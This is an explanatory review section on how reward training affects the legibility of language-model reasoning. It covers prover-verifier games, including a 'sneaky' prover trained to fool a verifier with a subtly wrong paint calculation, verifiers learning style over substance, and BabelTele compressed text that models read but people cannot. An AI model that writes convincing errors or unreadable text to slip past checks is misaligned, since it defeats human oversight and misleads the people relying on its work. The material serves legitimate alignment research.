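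Verdicts on whole answers are less conclusive. In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, two judges without a rubric compared a model's science answers from before and after it was trained with the sum. DeepSeek-V4-Pro preferred the trained model in 262 of 300 pairs, while GPT-5.6-luna preferred the untrained model in about 90% of the pairs where it had a consistent preference. The extra completeness seems to have raised DeepSeek's verdicts more than the extra length lowered them. Both judges preferred the untrained model on medical questions, so the evidence of harm is stronger for those questions.

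Doubao-lite, a judge from the same family as the model that supplied the training rewards, also measured a smaller decline. Its scores for appropriateness fell by 8.2 points, while DeepSeek-V4-Pro's fell by 28.1. A developer who evaluates with a model closely related to the training judge could miss most of the decline.

None of the studies in this section gave the trained models' answers to people with a deadline and counted the false claims they accepted. Wen and colleagues did test people under a time limit, but their rewards came from reward models and simple program tests, and they did not vary the number of claims. The 1.5 unchecked errors in the invented example were therefore calculated rather than measured. The real number could be lower if people skip the padding and check what matters, but it could also be higher. In one answer by a rubric-trained model, the instruction to call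 911 first appears after 2,165 characters, so a person reading 240 words a minute would need a minute and a half to reach it.

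## When text is scored by whether it works, not by whether it can be read

In training with rubrics, a judge reads the text and rates it. Developers can also train with a *functional score*, which depends only on what the text leads to, so nobody has to decide whether it is clear or well argued.

The most common functional score is whether the final answer is right. A program compares the number at the end of a mathematics solution with the known answer and ignores the reasoning above it. Another functional score is whether a second model, given the text, succeeds at a task, such as using notes on a document to answer questions about it.

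### What the score leaves out

Sullivan and Koller (2026), in *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training*, write out the first of these scores. For a question x with the right answer y, the expected reward is

Σ P(z given x) × P(y given x and z)

where the sum runs over every piece of reasoning z that the model might write. Reasoning counts only as a route to the answer. If a readable explanation and an unreadable one lead to the right answer equally often, they earn the same reward.

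Such training can make text longer or shorter, depending on the penalty per token. In an invented example, a model can write three versions of a solution, and its score is the percentage of right answers minus a penalty for length.

| Version | Tokens | Right answers | Score, no charge | Score, 5 points per 100 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One method, plainly explained | 200 | 70% | 70 | 60 |
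| Three methods in a row | 600 | 80% | 80 | 50 |
| Private shorthand | 60 | 68% | 68 | 65 |

The longest version scores highest when length isn't penalised, and the shorthand scores highest with the penalty applied. With these numbers, the plain explanation doesn't win at any penalty, because it is neither the most accurate nor the shortest, and the score gives no credit for being easy to check.

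### Correct solutions that people could not follow

The main test of this on people is *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs* (Kirchner, Chen and colleagues, 2024). The researchers took a model from the GPT-4 family that had learned from human-written mathematics and trained it on grade-school word problems, rewarding only correct final answers.

The model became much more accurate. Its solutions also grew longer because it began to solve each question in several ways. Later in training, the solutions became largely unintelligible, even when the answer was right. After about 8,000 training steps, accuracy dropped sharply because the solutions had reached the maximum length.

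The researchers gave 75 contractors 45 seconds to judge each solution, without a calculator or scratch paper, and collected 15,983 judgments across all their tests. Anyone who ran out of time had to guess from what they had read. Each person saw equal numbers of correct and incorrect solutions from each model.

Contractors could reliably judge solutions from the starting model, but they were slower and less accurate with solutions from the trained one. OpenAI's own account, *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024), reports that they made nearly twice as many errors. Their accuracy fell most on questions that the trained model often got wrong, where checking is most useful.

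The researchers classed a solution as correct if its final answer was right, but they asked people to judge the whole argument. Anyone who rejected a garbled argument with the right final answer was therefore marked wrong. The reported accuracy combines these rejections with acceptances of wrong solutions, so it does not show that people accepted twice as many wrong solutions. The solutions also became longer and stranger at the same time, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of length from that of strangeness.

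Sullivan and Koller suggest that the strange wording arises when a model has to learn something new. They trained three small models on grade-school problems in two ways, by imitating human-written solutions and by reinforcement learning on the final answer. Other small models then read part of each solution, without the question, and guessed which answer the writer had given.

| Model | Right answers before training | Easier to follow after training |
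|---|---|---|
| Llama | 6% | Imitation |
| Gemma | 2% | Imitation |
| Qwen | 41% | About the same |

The middle column counts the first answer when a model gave several. Qwen could already solve many of the problems, and much of its gain came from learning to stop after answering, so it had little else to learn. Llama and Gemma had more to learn, and their wording changed more.

This fits the explanation, but three models and one set of problems are weak evidence for it. Imitation also had an advantage because it taught the models to write like people. The readers were models, so the result does not show how much harder the solutions were for people.

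Sullivan and Koller also repeated each training run from five random starting points. After reinforcement learning, Llama models from different runs were worse at following one another's reasoning than models trained by imitation were, and the same was true of Gemma models. Each run seems to have produced its own habits, so a model may be poor at following the reasoning of another model with the same origin and training.

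Users have noticed odd wording in finished products too. Sullivan and Koller reproduce an example of "Claudish", a nickname for the style of Anthropic's Claude models: "Merge is owner-gated; only owners can land." In plain English, this means "Only owners can merge." This anecdote does not establish that reinforcement learning produced the style.

### The prover-verifier game

Kirchner and colleagues tried to keep solutions readable by training the model against a weaker checker. Their method adapts the *prover-verifier game*, which Anil and colleagues proposed in 2021. The *prover* is the large model that writes solutions, and the *verifier* is a smaller model that estimates whether a solution is correct. Training alternates between them:

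1. The verifier learns from solutions that the program has already marked correct or incorrect.
2. The prover writes new solutions in one of two roles. In the *helpful* role, it earns a reward for correct solutions that convince the verifier. In the *sneaky* role, it earns a reward for incorrect solutions that convince the verifier.
3. The new solutions join the verifier's training data, so a trick that worked in one round is less likely to work in the next.

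The reward compares the verifier's score for a solution with the average for that question and role. Suppose a correct solution scores 0.6 above average. It earns 0.6 in the helpful role and −0.6 in the sneaky role, and an incorrect solution with the same score earns the reverse. Any solution that does not score above average gets −1, so a helpful prover earns a positive reward only when its solution is correct and the verifier scores it above average.

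The aim is a pair of properties:

- *Completeness*: the helpful prover writes correct solutions and the verifier accepts them.
- *Soundness*: the verifier rejects every incorrect solution that a sneaky prover of the same kind can write.

Soundness requires more than rejecting ordinary mistakes, because training rewards the sneaky prover for hiding its mistakes. In practice, Kirchner and colleagues could test only a limited set of attacks. They trained new sneaky provers against each verifier and counted the steps before one succeeded. Later verifiers generally took more steps to fool, and larger ones were harder to fool.

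The game can also fail without anyone noticing if the verifier learns to recognise the style of sneaky solutions instead of their errors. When the researchers tried a reward that put correctness ahead of persuasion, the helpful and sneaky solutions stayed easy to tell apart by style, so a verifier could do well in training while learning little about mathematics. Under the reward described above, a very small model could tell the two kinds of solution apart almost perfectly at the end of the first round but did little better than chance in the last.

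### How people judged the results

In the main run, the prover's original training used about a thousand times as much computing power as the verifier's. The helpful prover became more accurate over the rounds, and contractors given 45 seconds judged its solutions more accurately and quickly. By the end, they could judge its solutions as well as the starting model's, although the prover was now right much more often.

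No person took part in the training, but making solutions easier for a small model to check also made them easier for hurried people to check. This is the best evidence so far that a model can replace a human reader.

The sneaky prover's mistakes became harder to find. In one late example, two flatmates are painting 1,150 square feet, and each gallon covers 400. The solution is orderly and explains every step, but it gives 1,150 / 400 as 3.25 instead of 2.875. Rounding up then gives four gallons instead of three, and each flatmate's share comes to $100 instead of $75. A person without a calculator could easily accept that division.

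People became less accurate at judging sneaky solutions over the rounds, but this result comes from a pilot test whose design the researchers admit was flawed. Ten people judged the rounds in order over a month, with a minute per solution. The real decline was larger than the measured one if practice improved their judgment, but there may have been no real decline if they grew tired or bored. Separate ratings by GPT-4 support the idea that the errors became subtler, because it rated the average passage in a sneaky solution as sounder over the rounds, while the worst passage remained bad.

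The experiment used one set of easy problems with known answers, and the game depends on those answers to determine which solutions to reward. The game has no obvious equivalent for a legal memo or a medical reply, where people may disagree about the right answer.

### What legibility costs

Solutions from training with the prover-verifier game were readable but less often correct than those from training on answers alone. Researchers call this loss of accuracy a *legibility tax*. According to OpenAI, the game achieved half of the improvement that training on answers alone did. Kim and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, put the accuracies at about 60% with the game and 80% with training on answers alone.

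Kirchner and colleagues suspected that their method overstated the tax, because the model had to use the same text to find the answer and to explain it. They suggested having one model solve the problem by any method and a second model write the explanation.

Kim and Lee built such a system. They first trained a *solver* to produce correct answers, then a *translator* to turn its solutions into a form a smaller verifier could check. The translator loses reward if it changes the solver's answer or makes a wrong answer convincing. A sneaky translator tries to fool the verifier, as in the original game.

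| System | Right answers |
|---|---|
| Model before training | 9.6% |
| Solver trained for correct answers | 57.0% |
| Solver with translator | 56.9% |
| Single prover, similar to the original game | 22.3% |

The translator kept the solver's answer 99.8% of the time, so almost no accuracy was lost. Its explanations also became shorter and more structured over the rounds. But Kim and Lee did not test them on people, so their results don't show whether a hurried person could check the answer. They also note that their single prover had no room to reason before writing its proof, which may explain part of its low score.

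A translation may also justify the right answer with an argument the solver never used. This is harmless to someone who only wants to know whether the answer is right, but it could mislead someone who wants to learn how the model works or what it was trying to do.

Sullivan and Koller prove that any limit on how far a model may drift from human language also limits the reward it can reach. The proof depends on their definition of drift as the *KL divergence* between human writing and the model's, which measures how badly the model predicts what people would write. This measure covers the answers as well as the reasoning, and it becomes infinite if the model assigns zero probability to something a person might write.

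People sometimes write wrong answers, so a model that never made a mistake would have drifted infinitely far from human text, even if it explained every solution in perfect English. The theorem therefore does not prove that readable reasoning reduces accuracy.

Sullivan and Koller acknowledge that the answers alone can produce the drift. They reply that if a model kept to human reasoning but gave right answers on problems people usually get wrong, it would have changed what the reasoning means. But a model could also write new and correct reasoning in ordinary language, as mathematicians do. Experiments are needed to measure how much performance a model loses by staying legible, and Sullivan and Koller have not yet tested this theorem experimentally. They do cite an earlier result in which penalizing the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 for mixing languages made its text more readable but lowered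 its performance.

### Explanations that help a weaker model

Researchers can also measure an explanation by what a reader does with it. In *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models*, Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito (2026) collected 84,396 pieces of reasoning that 12 models had written about mathematics, science and logic problems. They gave two much weaker models steadily longer opening portions of each piece and recorded how often the weaker models then reached the right answer. The explanation's score, which they call *transfer utility*, is the average over all the portions.

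The table gives results for six of the models. Rank 1 is the shortest reasoning or the most helpful.

| Model | Own accuracy | Rank for shortness | Rank for helping weaker models |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 81% | 4 | 11 |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking | 70% | 10 | 1 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 70% | 11 | 3 |
| Magistral-Small | 62% | 2 | 12 |
| OpenReasoning-32B | 58% | 12 | 2 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 49% | 1 | 7 |

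The most accurate model was among the least helpful, perhaps because it skipped steps that a weaker reader needed. The three most helpful models wrote at great length, but the ranking stayed similar after the researchers adjusted for length, so length does not fully explain it.

OpenReasoning averaged 5,716 tokens, or roughly 4,300 words, which would take a person 18 minutes to read at 240 words a minute. Gemma-3-12B averaged 686 tokens, which would take about two minutes. A developer who trained for transfer utility without penalizing length could produce explanations that suit a small model but take many times longer to read than a human rater has.

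Transfer utility measures how well an explanation guides a reader to the correct answer, but it also leaves untested whether the reader would notice an error. Roytburg and colleagues used only problems that all the large models had answered correctly, so the weaker models were never given reasoning that led to a wrong answer. An explanation could therefore score well by being easy to follow and trust.

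### Text that models can read and people cannot

When tokens are scarce, developers have a reason to compress text that only models will use. In *Large Language Models Do Not Always Need Readable Language*, Zhu, Peng and colleagues (2026) tested how far this compression can go. They told models to shorten documents for "another equally intelligent LLM" while keeping all the information. The models could use words from any language and replace whole phrases with symbols or emoji. The researchers call the result *BabelTele*.

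One long court judgment became about a page of Greek letters for the parties, Chinese legal terms, arrows, dates and ticks. Ordinary language models predict such text very poorly. Llama-3-8B's *perplexity*, roughly the number of equally likely options it has at each token, was about 10 on the original documents and 177 on the BabelTele versions.

Zhu and colleagues took ten long passages with three multiple-choice questions each. Paid university students answered the questions after reading either the original or the BabelTele version, and Gemini 3.1 Pro answered them from both. The paper presents the scores in a chart, and arxiviq, in a summary also called *Large Language Models Do Not Always Need Readable Language*, gives these values:

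| Reader | Original text | BabelTele |
|---|---|---|
| University students | 56.1% | 35.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 90.0% | 98.7% |

Guessing would score 25%, so the students lost about two thirds of their lead over chance. They also found BabelTele harder to read. No students in the comparison read a plain summary of similar length, so some of the loss could come from compression in general. But the model could still answer nearly every question, so the necessary details must have survived.

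Gemini's higher score on BabelTele is probably a fluke, since the gain amounts to fewer than three of the 30 questions. On 214 questions from the same collection, its accuracy fell from 97.2% with the originals to 88.3% with its own compressed versions.

Other models could read BabelTele without special training, but their success depended heavily on which model had written it. On those 214 questions, six models scored 93% to 97% with the original texts, 89% to 94% with GPT-5.4's compressed versions, and only 69% to 77% with Kimi's. The models also often had to reason for longer when the text was compressed. DeepSeek used an average of 473 tokens to answer from the original, 773 from GPT-5.4's version and 2,493 from Kimi's.

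The same method can shorten the notes an AI agent keeps as its memory of earlier conversations. Zhu and colleagues compared three kinds of notes on a standard memory test.

| Notes | Tokens per question | Right answers |
|---|---|---|
| Full conversations | 2,820 | 64.8% |
| Plain summaries | 1,366 | 61.1% |
| BabelTele | 1,382 | 62.5% |

BabelTele and ordinary summaries both halved the cost. At nearly the same length, BabelTele, which gives up readability, scored about a point and a half higher than the summaries. A developer who wants people to be able to inspect an agent's memory would lose very little here by keeping it in plain language.

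The researchers also compressed the messages between two agents working on research tasks. This cut token use by 39% when both agents used Gemini and by 44% when Gemini was paired with GPT-5.4, and the agents kept at least 96% of their original score. No person tried to read the compressed memories or messages. Apart from the test on students, there seem to be no studies that optimised notes, memory files or prompts for a model and then measured how well people understood them.

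The models wrote BabelTele because they were told to ignore human readers, and no training rewarded them for it. The study therefore shows that models can use text that people cannot follow, but not that they would write it without being asked. BabelTele's high perplexity also makes it easy to detect automatically. A perplexity check would not flag the flatmates' paint calculation, which is in ordinary English but contains one incorrect division.

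### When a model reader can stand in for a person

A model is a good substitute for a hurried human reader if the same texts are hard for both. Kirchner and colleagues' small verifier met this condition for grade-school mathematics, but variations on the experiment suggest that the result depended on the choice of verifier and reward.

When the prover had about 10,000 times the verifier's training compute, training became unstable. One reply to a question about a father's age repeated phrases about "useful concepts" and concluded that he paid 385 dollars. The researchers suspect that a verifier this weak may be unable to check a solution at all. When the verifier was as large as the prover, the prover was accurate but its solutions were hard to read. The verifier also did not become more robust from round to round, possibly because a sneaky prover can more easily predict the mistakes of a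 model like itself. Poorly chosen training settings could also have caused both failures.

The reward also mattered. In another version, the prover had no roles and earned its reward only by convincing the verifier, much as in ordinary training on a model judge's score. The verifier became somewhat harder to fool, but people's accuracy did not change significantly across the rounds. That finding is weak evidence because it comes from the flawed pilot, but it gives developers no reason to expect that training for a model judge's approval alone will make text easier for people to check.

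How well a model can replace a human reader also depends on the subject. Roytburg and colleagues found that in mathematics and logic, weak models could more easily verify explanations with high transfer utility. The link was weaker when the answer depended on facts. If neither the model nor the person has a source for a fact, their agreement is not evidence that it is true.

People who try to save time by checking only the important steps of a model's reasoning may choose the wrong ones, because a step's importance can be hard to judge from how it reads. In *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026) measured how much each step changed a model's chance of reaching the right answer, then trained another model to predict this from the text. The predictions improved strongly for incorrect solutions but remained far from perfect for correct ones. However, the steps that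 help a model succeed are not always the ones a person most needs to check.

A strong model with no limit on length is a poor substitute for a hurried rater. It can follow BabelTele, fill in skipped steps and read for the equivalent of 18 minutes without penalty, so its success is weak evidence of what a person could do in three minutes. A better substitute would be weaker than the writer, have only the sources the person has, and read no more words than the person has time for. It would also be tested on wrong solutions that another model had written to fool it.

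Even then, developers would need to test with people whether the match holds for each new kind of text. Kirchner and colleagues did this for grade-school mathematics with 75 contractors, each of whom worked at most four hours.
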